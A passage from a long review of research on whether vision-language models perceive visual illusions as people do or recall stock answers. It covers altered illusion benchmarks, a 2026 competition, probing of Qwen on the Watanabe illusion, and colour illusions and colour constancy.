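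Another difficulty is that both models got worse on the controls as the alterations grew stronger, with GPT-5 falling from about 70% accuracy to 25%. If a stronger alteration simply means a bigger difference between the targets, accuracy should have risen. With inducers, Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy did rise, from 22% to 40%, as it should for a model that uses the image, while GPT-5's stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength. Until someone explains the decline, it is hard to trust the fraction's denominator, accuracy on the controls, as a measure of how well a model sees.

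Results for single illusions avoid some of these problems, and they are more striking than the averages. This is how often four models were right about unequal targets:

| Model | Müller-Lyer, no inducers | Müller-Lyer, inducers | Ebbinghaus, no inducers | Ebbinghaus, inducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 1% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 1% | 93% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 61% | 95% | 96% |
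| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32% | 99% | 45% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell bare unequal lines apart nearly every time, but almost never did so once the lines had Müller-Lyer fins. Sun and colleagues read its overall *R* of 1.01 as a sign that memory and vision had about equal influence, but on this figure memory dominated. Qwen3-VL-235B showed the opposite pattern on the Müller-Lyer lines, then failed completely on the Ebbinghaus circles. Recall therefore seems to depend on the figure as much as on the model, which a single *R* per model doesn't show.

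Sun and colleagues also showed the models the inducers alone, such as the Müller-Lyer fins without the lines between them, and asked the usual question about whether the two lines were equal. GPT-5 gave the same answer as for the full figure every time, and it did the same with the Ebbinghaus rings when the central circles were missing, so it can't have reached those answers by comparing the lines or circles. The test is somewhat unfair, since the question presupposes the missing lines and the final answer had to be yes or no.

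### Attempts to make a model look

If recognising the figure triggers the stock answer, it might help to tell the model to set aside what it knows. When Sun and colleagues did this with GPT-5, as mentioned in the previous section, its accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on the altered size illusions but fell from 98% to 14% on the originals. Its answers changed mainly where there were inducers. It still called equal bare targets equal 100% of the time, so it had not begun to call everything different, and its accuracy on unequal bare targets rose only from 60% to 65%.

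A switch from recall to plain comparison would explain the 66%, which is almost the same as GPT-5's score on the bare unequal targets, but not the drop on the originals. GPT-5 judged equal targets correctly when they stood alone, so plain comparison would have kept its score on the originals near 100%. Either the inducers bias what GPT-5 extracts from the image, as they do for people, or it treated the instruction as a request for how the targets look.

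Other models' scores changed less. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 19 points on the originals and gained 28 on the altered figures, and three of the smaller Qwen models improved on both. When Vo and colleagues gave similar instructions on their own test, telling models to rely only on the details of the image or to double-check their answers, accuracy barely improved.

Sun and colleagues drew alignment marks and measuring grids over the size illusions, which should have made the sizes easier to compare. With these additions, the models gained an average of 6 points on the original illusions but lost 7 on the altered figures, where they needed to look at the image.

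The DataCV Workshop (2026) turned the problem into a competition in February 2026. Entrants had to get an existing model, without training it, to answer yes/no questions about classic illusions, some of them altered. The score was the average of accuracy on the originals and accuracy on the altered images, so a model that always gave the stock answer would get 50%.

*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.48% accuracy with Claude Opus 4.6, with 98.57% on the original images and 82.38% on the altered ones. The team's program identified the type of illusion from keywords in the question and processed the image accordingly. For the Ebbinghaus circles, it isolated the two targets, mirrored one half of the image and laid it over the other, so that any difference in size would show up as a ring.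 For the café wall, whose straight edges look tilted, it added red reference lines. The model then answered five times, and the program took the majority answer. Without any of this help, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.75% on a small sample the team had labelled by hand.

The improvement is large, but it's not clear how much of it comes from preventing recall. Two overlaid circles no longer look like the Ebbinghaus figure, so there is less to recognise, but any difference in size also shows up as a ring, which is easier to detect than a difference between two separate circles. For the Müller-Lyer lines, Zha and colleagues left most of the pictures unchanged and used a prompt that allowed "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic". That prompt favours the stock answer, "equal", so it would raise the score on the originals even if the model relied on the image no more than before.

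Zha and colleagues also write that they came second, 0.47% behind the winner, which is difficult to reconcile with the other accounts. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) won the silver medal, and the leaderboard in their paper, *Beyond Shortcuts*, lists the winner at 71.67%, their own entry at 69.05%, and no score near 90%. Their method was to prompt the model not to estimate lengths or angles, to separate the targets from the background, and to consider the opposite answer before replying. The winner's 71.67% combined 81.43% on original images and 61.90% on altered ones, and no team on that leaderboard scored above 68% on the altered images.

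Wang and Wang (2026), who won the gold medal, report in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* that the rules forbade methods that compute the answer by measurement. Zha and colleagues insist that their processing only produced visual aids. Whether the organisers agreed might explain the discrepancy, but this is a guess.

Wang and Wang mostly used Gemini 3 Flash and gave it tools for drawing lines, cropping regions and placing the crops side by side. Without the tools, the models they tried were nearly perfect on the originals and well below chance on the altered images. With the tools, Gemini sometimes produced good evidence and then gave an answer that contradicted it. To check whether a line in a Hering figure was straight, Gemini drew a straight reference line next to it, usually in the right place. In altered figures, the line being checked visibly curved away from the reference line,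 but Gemini often still reported that it was straight. Wang and Wang don't say how many times this happened, but a badly drawn or misplaced reference line can't easily explain it.

They attribute the errors to the training data. Nearly every picture on the web that looks like a famous illusion is a genuine one, so the data contains few cases in which the stock answer is wrong. They also doubt that the models have inherited human misperceptions, because different figures can mislead people in either direction, while the models' errors were all towards the stock answer. This is a reasonable argument about the questions of physical fact that the competition asked. It doesn't establish why models give the apparent answer when someone asks how a picture looks.

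### What "same" proves in the newer Claude models

The models in these tests date from early 2026 or before. In Watanabe's data from October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never gave the illusion answer when asked for the physical fact. This could be because Sonnet compared the lines and found them equal.

The images don't allow that conclusion, because a model that compares what is drawn and a model that recalls the familiar figure would give identical answers to the whole set. Watanabe's drawings fill the first three columns of the table at the start of this section and leave the fourth empty. The two lines are equal in every Müller-Lyer image that has fins, including the reversed ones, because the reversal moves the fins without changing the lengths. Real differences of 10% occur in only 22 of the 300 images, all of them controls (two of the four for each of 11 illusions).

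Watanabe writes that the models resolved the real differences "in the same displays", but those displays had no inducers, the added elements (such as fins) that create the illusion. In VI-Probe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 94% of the bare unequal lines correctly but only 1% of those with fins, so a good score on bare lines does not rule out almost total reliance on recall when fins are present.

Five figures from the previous section also provide direct evidence that the newer models sometimes answer from recognition, because the models gave the illusion answer for the control images too. For example, they called a set of plain circles a spiral, although Watanabe had drawn every image from scratch. New drawings therefore do not protect against recall if the general layout is familiar.

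In those cases the models had recalled the apparent answer because the question was about looks. A model can learn from textbooks both that the lines look different and that they are equal, then give whichever answer fits the question. GPT-4o did roughly this with Shinozaki and colleagues' fakes. Recall of this kind would also produce the sharp switch between "looks" and "actually" in Watanabe's data, without any comparison of lengths.

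Sonnet's answers about how the image looks did follow the fins when they swapped places, but as the previous section explained, a model only needs to find the splayed fins to do this.

Chen's 2026 experiment comes closer to filling the empty column. Its figures had real differences with the inducers in place, and the inducers had almost no effect on Claude Opus 5.5's answers. This is good evidence against a strong illusion effect in that model, but weaker evidence against recall, because "Which red line is longer?" implies that one of them is longer and so discourages the stock answer that they are equal. A better test of recall would ask whether the lines are equal.

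The missing images would be easy to make, since Watanabe has released the drawing code and it takes the dimensions of each figure as parameters. Both lines would keep their fins, but one would have to be 10% longer. In half of the drawings, the longer line should be the one that the fins make look longer, and in the rest it should be the other line. With only the second kind, a "same" answer could mean either that the model was recalling the figure or that the illusion had cancelled out the real difference. If Sonnet 5.5 picked the longer line in both kinds, it would be comparing lengths. If it answered "same" in both, it would be recalling the figure. If it went wrong only when the fins made the longer line look shorter, they would be misleading it in much the way they mislead people.

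## Where in the model the human-like answer arises

If a VLM answers as people do about a figure it has never come across, the answer must come from how the model processes the picture, not from recall. The vision encoder could distort the picture, for example by coding a tilted line as flatter than it is. Or the encoder could pass on accurate vectors, and the language model could turn them into the answer a person would give.

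Human descriptions in the training data could also make answers human-like, by influencing the encoder, the language model or both. Finding the stage at which an answer becomes human-like therefore doesn't explain why it does. Networks that never learned language are useful here because human descriptions of pictures can't have influenced them.

### Illusions in networks without language

Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, trained a network called PredNet to predict the next frame of videos filmed by cameras on the caps of people spending a day at Disney World. They then fed it the still rotating-snakes figure 20 times in a row and compared the first two frames it predicted. The rings turned slightly between the two frames, in the direction people see. This happened only after the network had trained on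 about 400,000 frames, and similar rings that look still to people turned very little. In a follow-up with 1,500 images, Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, found that such networks could separate motion illusions from ordinary paintings and photographs.

Much simpler networks respond to some brightness illusions. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* (2018), Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues trained three networks with a single hidden layer to repair photographs by removing noise, removing blur or correcting the colour of the light, with one network for each task. They then passed five greyscale illusions through each network and checked whether the output changed in the way people see. The denoising network matched human perception on four of the five. The other two shifted the greys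 of one figure, the Dungeon illusion, in the opposite direction from people. Adding layers that shrink the image also reversed the Dungeon effect in a deeper denoising network. A longer study by the same group, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), concluded that the networks' illusions might be quite different in nature from people's.

So a network can show an illusion without learning from human descriptions, just by training on an ordinary image task. But the task and the network's design determine which illusions appear, so we can't assume these results apply to a VLM's encoder, which developers train differently. They don't even hold for motion networks in general. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed the rotating snakes to ten networks that estimate motion, and simulated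 the eye movements that help people see the effect. Only one network, whose design imitates human motion processing, produced rotation resembling what people see. It did so for grey and blue-yellow rings, but often estimated the opposite direction for red-green rings.

### The York University result

In October 2026, Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* reported that AI vision systems miss the motion aftereffect, an illusion that affects humans and other primates. After someone has watched movement in one direction for a while, a still object appears displaced in the other direction. The report was based on Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues' *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (2026).

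Twenty-two people watched stripes drift left or right, first for 30 seconds and then for 3 seconds at a time. After each exposure, they saw a still picture for a tenth of a second and clicked where the object's centre had been. Their clicks shifted 0.20° of visual angle to the left after rightward drift and 0.13° to the right after leftward drift, a gap of 0.33°. The researchers also trained a decoder to read an object's position from neurons in macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. They trained it on responses recorded before the macaques saw the stripes and applied it unchanged to responses recorded afterwards. The decoded positions showed a gap of 0.84° in the same direction as in people, although only the shift after rightward drift was statistically reliable.

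Yakubovskaya and colleagues point out that ordinary image networks couldn't have shown this effect, because they process one picture at a time and keep no trace of the earlier stripes. The two video networks they tested are more informative because they take in earlier frames. The gap was 0.019° in SlowFast, about 6% of the human value, and practically zero in ConvRNN. Making the units of image networks respond less after long exposure, as neurons do, didn't produce the effect either. It appeared only when the researchers applied a transformation derived from the monkeys' neurons. Because that transformation already contained the monkeys' shift, the result is evidence that a network's features can carry such a shift, but not much evidence about how a network could develop one.

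None of these networks was a VLM, and the York result concerns the effect of what was shown before a picture. A Müller-Lyer figure produces its illusion with nothing shown before it, so the result doesn't show whether a VLM's encoder distorts the figure.

### A line that points at the top dot

The most direct attempt to locate a human-like answer inside a VLM is *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, November 2026). It uses a little-known figure in which a short line inside a circle at the lower left rises at 23.5° and 11 dots run down the right edge. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. The researchers asked 131 people which dot it would hit, counting once from the top and once from the bottom.

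Counting from the top, people answered 4.65 on average, and only six people (4.6%) gave the right answer. This agrees with an observation from 1968 that people see nearly horizontal lines as closer to horizontal than they are. Five VLMs answered the same questions about 60 times each and erred in the same direction as people. Only two of their 299 answers when counting from the top were right.

| | Average answer from the top | Average answer from the bottom | The second answer, converted to a count from the top |
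|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 5.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 6.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 7.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 8.03 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 9.52 |

The models are unlikely to be recalling the answer from their training data, because very little has been written about the figure. Watanabe and colleagues also asked four VLMs to name it, and none could in 80 attempts. These failures are evidence against recall in the commercial models, which usually named the Müller-Lyer, Poggendorff and Kanizsa figures. They are only weak evidence in the case of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which could hardly ever name those figures either.

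The agreement with people is much weaker evidence than it looks. The correct dot is at the end of the column, so nobody can miss in the other direction, and any error at all counts as human-like. Watanabe and colleagues measure the illusion with an index that averages the two errors:

index = ((answer from the top − 1) + (11 − answer from the bottom)) / 2

A model that ignored the line and always named the middle dot would answer 6 both times and score (5 + 5)/2 = 5. The two Qwen models scored 4.91 and 4.95, and Sonnet scored 5.17, while people scored 4.15.

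Counting from both ends gives a way to check this, because a model that has settled on one dot should name the same dot either way. Gemini did, at about the seventh dot, and people's two answers were only one dot apart. Sonnet answered "about four" from both ends, which means two dots nearly four places apart, and both Qwen models answered "about five" from both ends. These repeated answers look like a preference for certain numbers, which also occurs when models estimate slant.

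Gemini and GPT-5.5 Instant gave answers well below the middle of the column, which neither a favourite number nor a preference for the middle explains. They may have flattened the line as people do, though GPT-5.5's index of 7.78 is nearly twice the human one. They may also have picked dots because they were level with the visible piece of line, which is near the bottom of the picture. Watanabe and colleagues also had ChatGPT draw a star on the dot that the line would hit, and it chose roughly the sixth. Although this task didn't require a number, the sixth dot is the middle one, so a preference for the middle could still explain the choice.

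All the evidence about where the error arises comes from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the models whose answers look most like a number preference.

### What a probe can read from the encoder

Watanabe and colleagues first checked whether the encoder preserves the line's direction. They drew 68 versions of the figure, with four variants at each of 17 angles, and recorded the encoder's vectors for every image. They then fitted linear probes, which are linear models that estimate a property of an image from its vectors. They tested each probe by fitting it on 67 images and predicting the remaining one, and repeated this for every image.

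The probes' average error was 2.23° for the angle and 0.61 dots for the dot the line pointed at. The model's replies about the original figure were off by 4.22 dots counting from the top and 5.60 counting from the bottom. Using 0.71 dots as the probe's error, Watanabe and colleagues put the replies' error at six to eight times the probe's. They conclude that the bias most likely enters after the encoder.

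The probes establish that the encoder's output contains a good deal of information about the slope. They are weaker evidence that the encoder is free of bias, because a probe is trained on the correct answers. If the encoder coded every line as 5° too flat, the probe would learn to add 5°. Yakubovskaya and colleagues avoided this problem by training their decoder before the stripes and not retraining it afterwards, so a shift in the neurons' code would appear as an error. Qwen could be tested similarly by training the probe on complete lines that reach the dots, then applying it to short ones.

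The test was also rather easy. When one image was left out, the other three variants with the same angle stayed in the training set, so the probe was never tested on an unfamiliar angle. The probe's error also can't be compared directly with the error in the replies, because it is averaged over many angles, while the replies are about one image with its target at the far end of the column. A model that always answered "six" would be wrong by 5 dots on that image, but by only 2.7 dots on average if the targets were spread evenly down the column.

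### The "1" in the middle layers

A language model processes its input in a stack of layers (64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B), and normally only the last layer's output is converted into words. The logit lens converts the earlier layers' output too, showing which word would come next if processing stopped there. Watanabe and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's reply themselves, then read the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 at every layer.

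| Beginning of the reply | Leading digit around layers 35 to 45 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| "The line would hit the" | 1 | 5 leads with 29%, and 1 has 4% |
| "The line would hit dot number" | 1 | 4 and 5 have 19% each, and 1 has 9% |
| "The topmost dot is the" | 1 | 1 has 94% |
| "The number five is the" | 5 | 5 has 86% |

When the reply was about where the line would hit, the correct "1" led in the middle layers, peaking at a probability of 40% to 50%, and lost its lead between about layer 45 and the end. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the model forms the right answer and then overwrites it with the answer a person would give. Because this figure is so rare, they suspect the overwriting reflects what the model has learned from human descriptions of pictures in general.

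This assumes that the "1" means the model has found the line's target, and the paper's control gives a reason to doubt that. The control prompt, "The topmost dot is the", leads to "1st" regardless of the line, and "1" became the leading candidate in the same layers, so a "1" there can evidently come from the words alone. The usual question asks for a dot counted "from the top", and that phrase might be enough to suggest a "1". Qwen models also write numbers one digit at a time, so a "1" could be the start of "10" or "11".

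A general bias toward small digits is a less convincing explanation. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that language models produce small digits too often, but it attributes this mainly to the later layers, and in Qwen, support for "1" fell in those layers.

The late change to "5" is also ambiguous. It could be a human-like misjudgement of the line, or what a model outputs when it has no firm answer and has to choose a number between 1 and 11. The last layer's probabilities are spread over 4, 5 and 6, which fits both explanations.

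### Prompts that failed and the one that worked

Watanabe and colleagues then tried to change the answer by adding to the prompt, with 20 trials for each wording. With the original prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's average answer was 5.45. Telling it that the picture was a visual illusion, or the Watanabe illusion, gave 5.35. Telling it to ignore prior knowledge and use only the line's geometry gave 5.20, and having it describe the slope first gave 5.10. A hint that the line typically hits a dot near the top lowered the average to 4.20. The average came close to the truth, at 1.35, only when the prompt stated that the correct answer was the first dot.

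Watanabe and colleagues also placed 390 short texts before the question. Some cast the model as a sniper or a poet, and others put it in dense fog or zero gravity. The averages stayed between 5.52 and 6.40, and none of the conditions brought them closer to the right answer. Texts in the system message, which holds a model's standing instructions, moved the average from 5.52 to between 6.20 and 6.40, a little further from the correct dot and nearer the middle one, so the researchers' description of the centre of the answers as unchanged isn't quite accurate.

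These failures are to be expected if the model has a robust visual bias, but also if it can't work out the target and falls back on a number, since being told that a picture is an illusion doesn't help anyone extend a line. Every prompt also began by telling the model to answer from its "visual impression alone" and not to measure, which conflicts with the later instruction to use only the line's geometry.

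The success is also hard to interpret. The prompt gave Qwen the answer and then asked for its own visual estimate, "independently", and Qwen mostly repeated the number it had been given. In the instruction-ladder experiment, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually kept naming the side that looks longer after being told that the lines were equal. Qwen's reply shows that a stated answer can replace its estimate, but it does not show that its view of the line changed.

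### Images that would decide

Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that future tests should put the correct dot in the middle of the column. The most useful pair of images would have one line rising to the middle dot and one falling to it, because someone who sees lines as flatter than they are would err in opposite directions on the two. Putting more dots in the same space would distinguish a bias toward a position from a bias toward a number.

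| Image | If the model flattens the line | If it prefers the middle of the column | If it prefers the number 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line rises to dot 6 of 11 | Below dot 6 | Dot 6 | Dot 5 |
| Line falls to dot 6 of 11 | Above dot 6 | Dot 6 | Dot 5 |
| Line rises to dot 1 of 21, same column height | Same height on the page as with 11 dots | Dot 11 | Dot 5 |

Part of this would take very little work. The 68 images made for the probes already vary the angle, but the published replies are all about the original figure. Asking Qwen the usual question about each of the 68 would show whether its answers follow the line at all. Running the logit lens on the same images would help explain the "1". If the middle layers favour "6" when the line points at the sixth dot, the model has located the target and loses it later. If they still favour "1", that digit does not depend on the line.

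### How much weight the picture gets against the text

Qwen readily repeats a stated answer, which raises the question of how VLMs combine a picture with text that disagrees with it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured this in six VLMs from the Qwen, InternVL, Idefics and Phi families. Each model estimated a marker's position on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blob, blurred to varying degrees, and a sentence gave its position as an exact value or a range. On some trials, the image and the sentence disagreed by 5% or 10% of the scale.

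An ideal observer relies more on whichever source is more precise. If the errors of both sources follow a bell curve, the best weight for the image is

*w* = (1/σ²ᵢₘₐ₉ₑ) / (1/σ²ᵢₘₐ₉ₑ + 1/σ²ₜₑₓₜ)

where σ is the typical size of a source's error. With an error of 0.05 for the image and 0.10 for the text, *w* = 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. Xie and Alanwar estimated the errors from trials with only one source, calculated the ideal weights, and compared them with the weights implied by the models' answers.

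All six models gave the image more weight when they should have, but most didn't adjust enough. For every 0.10 increase in the ideal weight, the weight they gave the image rose by 0.011 (Phi-4-multimodal) to 0.082 (Qwen3-VL-32B). The ideal here was calculated as if every position in the stated range were equally likely. When it was calculated with a bell curve instead, two of the Qwen models adjusted almost perfectly.

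The averages don't show whether a model blended the image and the text or switched between them, though. Suppose the image shows 0.60 and the sentence implies 0.70. A model that blends them might always answer 0.67, but a model that copies the text on 70% of trials and reads the image on the rest has the same average. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence, so a middling weight often meant that the model was switching. However, with a clean image and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B put 70% of its weight on the image.

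A second experiment used pictures that conflicted with what the models had learned in training. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, for example by making a banana purple, and asked for the colour of "the banana" or of "the object" in a box. The models reported the colour in the picture on 64% to 79% of the clean images. Naming the object, instead of calling it "the object", lowered the chance of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. In five of the six models, the name's relative influence grew as the researchers reduced the colour in the photograph. Knowledge attached to a word can therefore change what a model reports about the same pixels, but the effect was small when the colours were clear.

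Xie and Alanwar cite other studies of conflicts between an image and prior knowledge, which partly support the idea that prior knowledge overrides the image late in the model. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that models encode the image correctly but go wrong when they weigh it against prior knowledge, and Lietzow and colleagues traced the override to a few components in the late layers. But Golovanevsky and colleagues, whose recoloured objects inspired the banana test, found that prior knowledge dominates in the early layers and the image in the later ones. So VLMs do not always resolve these conflicts as Qwen does with the Watanabe illusion, where its response is right in the middle layers and wrong at the end.

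## Colour: pixel values or perceived colour

When Xie and Alanwar turned a banana purple, anyone looking at the photograph could see the purple. In other pictures, people see a colour that isn't in the pixels. *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes* (Mao, Tang and Suhr, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of an athlete under a coloured filter. The uniform looks red, but no pixel in the image is red, and the uniform's own pixels are grey or a yellowish green.

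### Why the uniform looks red

The light that reaches a camera from a surface depends on the surface and on the lighting. In a simple model, this holds separately for the red, green and blue values of a pixel:

pixel value = share of the light that the surface reflects × strength of the light

Suppose a uniform reflects 80% of red light and 20% of green and blue light. In white light its pixels are (0.80, 0.20, 0.20), which is red. In greenish-blue light with strengths (0.20, 1, 1), they become (0.16, 0.20, 0.20), which is nearly grey. A white shirt that reflects 90% of all light becomes (0.18, 0.90, 0.90) in the same light. Dividing the uniform's values by the shirt's gives (0.89, 0.22, 0.22), which is red again.

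People correct for the colour of the light without noticing it, so surfaces keep roughly the same apparent colour when the lighting changes. Vision scientists call this colour constancy. Part of it comes from chromatic adaptation, in which the visual system responds less to whatever colour dominates the light. This is why white paper looks white under a yellowish lamp.

In *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026) describe three cues that people use for colour constancy. The first is the colour immediately around the object. The second is the brightest area of the scene, which the visual system takes to be white, like the shirt in the example. The third is the average colour of the scene, which the visual system takes to be grey. They measure constancy by having people pick out a remembered object under new lighting.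 Picking the object with the same surface scores 100%, and picking the one that sends the same light to the eye as before scores 0%.

"What colour is the uniform?" is normally a question about the uniform itself rather than a region of the image. The person asking may want to know which team the athlete plays for, and the physical answer, "greyish green", would point to the wrong team. The apparent answer and the scene answer are both "red". The grey pixels are evidence that the uniform is red, as long as the rest of the picture reveals the lighting. In the lighting above, a uniform that really was mid-grey would have pixels of about (0.10, 0.50, 0.50) and look distinctly greenish blue.

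A surface's apparent colour isn't always its real colour. In another of Mao and colleagues' pictures, two patches of wall have identical pixels, but the one on a brighter background looks darker. If the background is brighter because more light falls on that part of the wall, the patch there must have a darker surface, and people are right. They are wrong if the background is just painted a lighter colour, and it may not be possible to tell which is the case from the picture alone.

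### The Realistic Color Illusion Dataset

Mao and colleagues wanted pictures that models could not have memorised, so they generated 19,000 realistic images, half with an illusion and half without. The background changes how light or dark a colour looks in the 8,000 contrast images, and dark stripes do so in the 9,000 stripe images. To make both types, a program drew simple coloured shapes and an image generator turned them into realistic scenes with a similar layout of colours. The other 2,000 are filter images, like the one of the athlete. They are ordinary photographs dominated by one colour, with a filter that leaves no pixels of that colour.

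The researchers recruited 241 people and had five of them judge each image. An image counted as an illusion if it fooled most of the five, and as a control if all five agreed with the pixel values. Only 21.6% of the illusion images fooled all five, so the "human" answer is usually a majority view.

The models are old and include LLaVA-1.5, CogVLM and InternVL2, all from 2024 or earlier. Without extra training, the models Mao and colleagues checked, including GPT-4o, were only slightly better than chance at comparing two colours, even in the control images. The researchers therefore first trained the open models on images without illusions. These models then got more than 75% of the controls right but did much worse on the illusions.

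Adding "based on pixel values" or "based on human perception" to the question had little effect on the answers. This may be partly because the preliminary training used both phrases only on images where the pixels and people agree, so the models practised giving the same answer to both. The result is therefore weak evidence that models in general can't tell the two requests apart. The newer Claude models do change their answers with the wording, as an earlier section described.

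When asked about pixel values in contrast illusions, LLaVA-1.5 gave the human answer 41% of the time and the physical answer 35% of the time. Guessing among the three options would produce each answer about 33% of the time, so the human-like answers also need careful interpretation. The filter results are more convincing because the model had to name the colour itself, and it named the colour people see in about two-thirds of the images.

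### Larger models

Mao and colleagues tested several sizes of two model families, OFA and Unified-IO, on contrast illusions. Larger versions gave more human-like answers and fewer that matched the pixel values, even though the question was about pixel values. Zhang and colleagues had already found a similar trend in Unified-IO, so this evidence is only partly new.

Two broader tests seem to give conflicting results on the effect of model size. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 VLMs on a range of colour tasks. VLMs with larger language models did better on most tasks but slightly worse on colour illusions, where most VLMs scored between 30% and 50% and people scored 63%. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models did slightly better at colour constancy. The average score was 59%, and size explained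 about 10% of the variation.

Larger models could produce both results if they lean towards perceived colour. This would lower their scores on *ColorBench*, where the physical answer is marked correct, and raise them on the constancy test, where the stable surface colour is marked correct. Larger models may also just be better at answering questions, but that would explain only the constancy scores, not the decline on illusions.

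In *ColorBench*, reasoning step by step had a similar effect to model size. It lowered GPT-4o's score on the illusions from 50.5% to 44.1%, although it helped with most other colour tasks. Liang and colleagues read the replies and found that reasoning could lead a model to focus on the misleading surroundings instead of comparing the two colours. Most models did better on the illusions when the researchers converted the images to greyscale, which removes some of the surroundings' influence.

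### Training a model to give both answers

Mao and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on illusion images with two questions each. The question about pixel values was paired with the physical answer, and the question about human perception with the human answer. They call this mixed training. The table gives the shares of physical and human answers on test images with illusions. The remaining answers matched neither.

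| Illusion | Question asks about | Before: physical / human (%) | After: physical / human (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Pixel values | 35.4 / 41.2 | 83.9 / 6.9 |
| Contrast | Human perception | 32.4 / 37.4 | 8.1 / 79.0 |
| Stripe | Pixel values | 30.3 / 35.2 | 84.5 / 9.8 |
| Stripe | Human perception | 28.3 / 40.1 | 15.4 / 76.7 |
| Filter | Pixel values | 20.0 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 24.3 |
| Filter | Human perception | 19.8 / 64.6 | 12.1 / 82.3 |

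One small model learned to report both pixel values and perceived colour, and to tell from the question which to give, so developers don't have to choose between the two. When the researchers trained a separate model for each kind of answer, the one trained to report pixel values did so more than 90% of the time on contrast and stripe illusions. Learning both seems to have reduced accuracy slightly, though the questions in the two experiments were worded differently.

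The model may have got its contrast and stripe scores by learning to say "exactly the same" whenever the question mentioned pixels, which would be right for every illusion in which the two regions are identical. After mixed training, its accuracy on pictures with real differences would show whether it did. The filter results are less open to this doubt, because "the same" doesn't answer "What colour is the uniform?" The test images also came from the same generator as the training images, so it's unclear how well the skill carries over to other pictures.

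Most people who ask about a uniform's colour don't say whether they mean the pixel values or the perceived colour. Even with mixed training, the developer has to decide which one the model reports by default.

Prompts were less effective than training. Showing LLaVA three worked examples with physical answers raised its share of physical answers by about 25% on contrast and stripe illusions. Examples with human answers didn't make its answers more human-like, and no prompt had much effect on its answers about the filter images.

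### Vision, vocabulary and surroundings

Mao and colleagues tested whether the errors occur without language by training several vision-only networks to identify the darker of two rectangles, or to detect that they matched. The training set was 6,000 simple images without illusions. The networks were right on more than 95% of new images of that kind, but they were less accurate on images with illusions.

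Language can't have caused that fall in accuracy, but the fall doesn't mean that the networks erred in the same direction as people. The illusion images also contain colour combinations that were rare or missing in training, and a network can fail on unfamiliar images for reasons unrelated to illusions.

Heidari-Gorji and colleagues provide better evidence that vision alone can produce human-like colour judgements. They trained a network to recover the true colour of every surface in computer-generated scenes, without using any human judgements. They then tested it on a version of a task that 20 people had done in virtual reality, finding a grey lizard among coloured ones under red, green, blue or yellow light. Both the people and the network did well in ordinary scenes and worse when the researchers removed either the cue from the lizard's immediate surroundings or the cue from the scene's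 average colour. A network can therefore come to depend on some of the same cues as people by learning to report true surface colours.

Language may still influence a VLM's answers. Mao and colleagues asked PALO, a multilingual VLM, about contrast illusions in English, Chinese and Russian. They expected it to follow the pixels more closely for colours that its training text describes in finer detail. In the English text, for example, 50.7% of mentions of red have a modifier, as in "dark red". Russian has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboj*) and dark blue (*sinij*), so they counted every Russian mention of blue as detailed. PALO's answers did match the pixels more often for colours described in finer detail. This is only a correlation across a few colours in one model, and the colours may differ in other ways, such as how often they appear in the training images.

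In the filter images, both people and LLaVA were least likely to see the original colour when the picture contained a single object, and most likely to see it in complex scenes. Mao and colleagues interpret this as an effect of prior knowledge. They also mention colour constancy, which offers a more specific explanation because a scene with many objects gives more evidence of how the filter has changed every colour, whereas knowing an object's usual colour would help just as much when the object is alone.

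### Remembered colours

Many tests of this kind are still hard to interpret, because a model may already know an object's usual colour. Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* describes how the computer engineer Dimitris Papailiopoulos informally tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model. The model often named the colour that a person would see, including in a photograph of sashimi that still looks pink under a blue filter. Papailiopoulos made the picture himself, so it couldn't have been in the training data, and OpenAI said that it doesn't correct the colours of images before the model processes them.

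This makes it unlikely that GPT-4V had memorised the picture, but it could still have learned that sashimi is often pink. The athlete's uniform is a better test because uniforms come in many colours. The neuroscientist Blake Richards told the magazine that the results show our own tendency is "almost surely the result of simple exposure to data". But the tests suggest, at most, that exposure to data is enough to produce the tendency in a model, and people might acquire it in another way.

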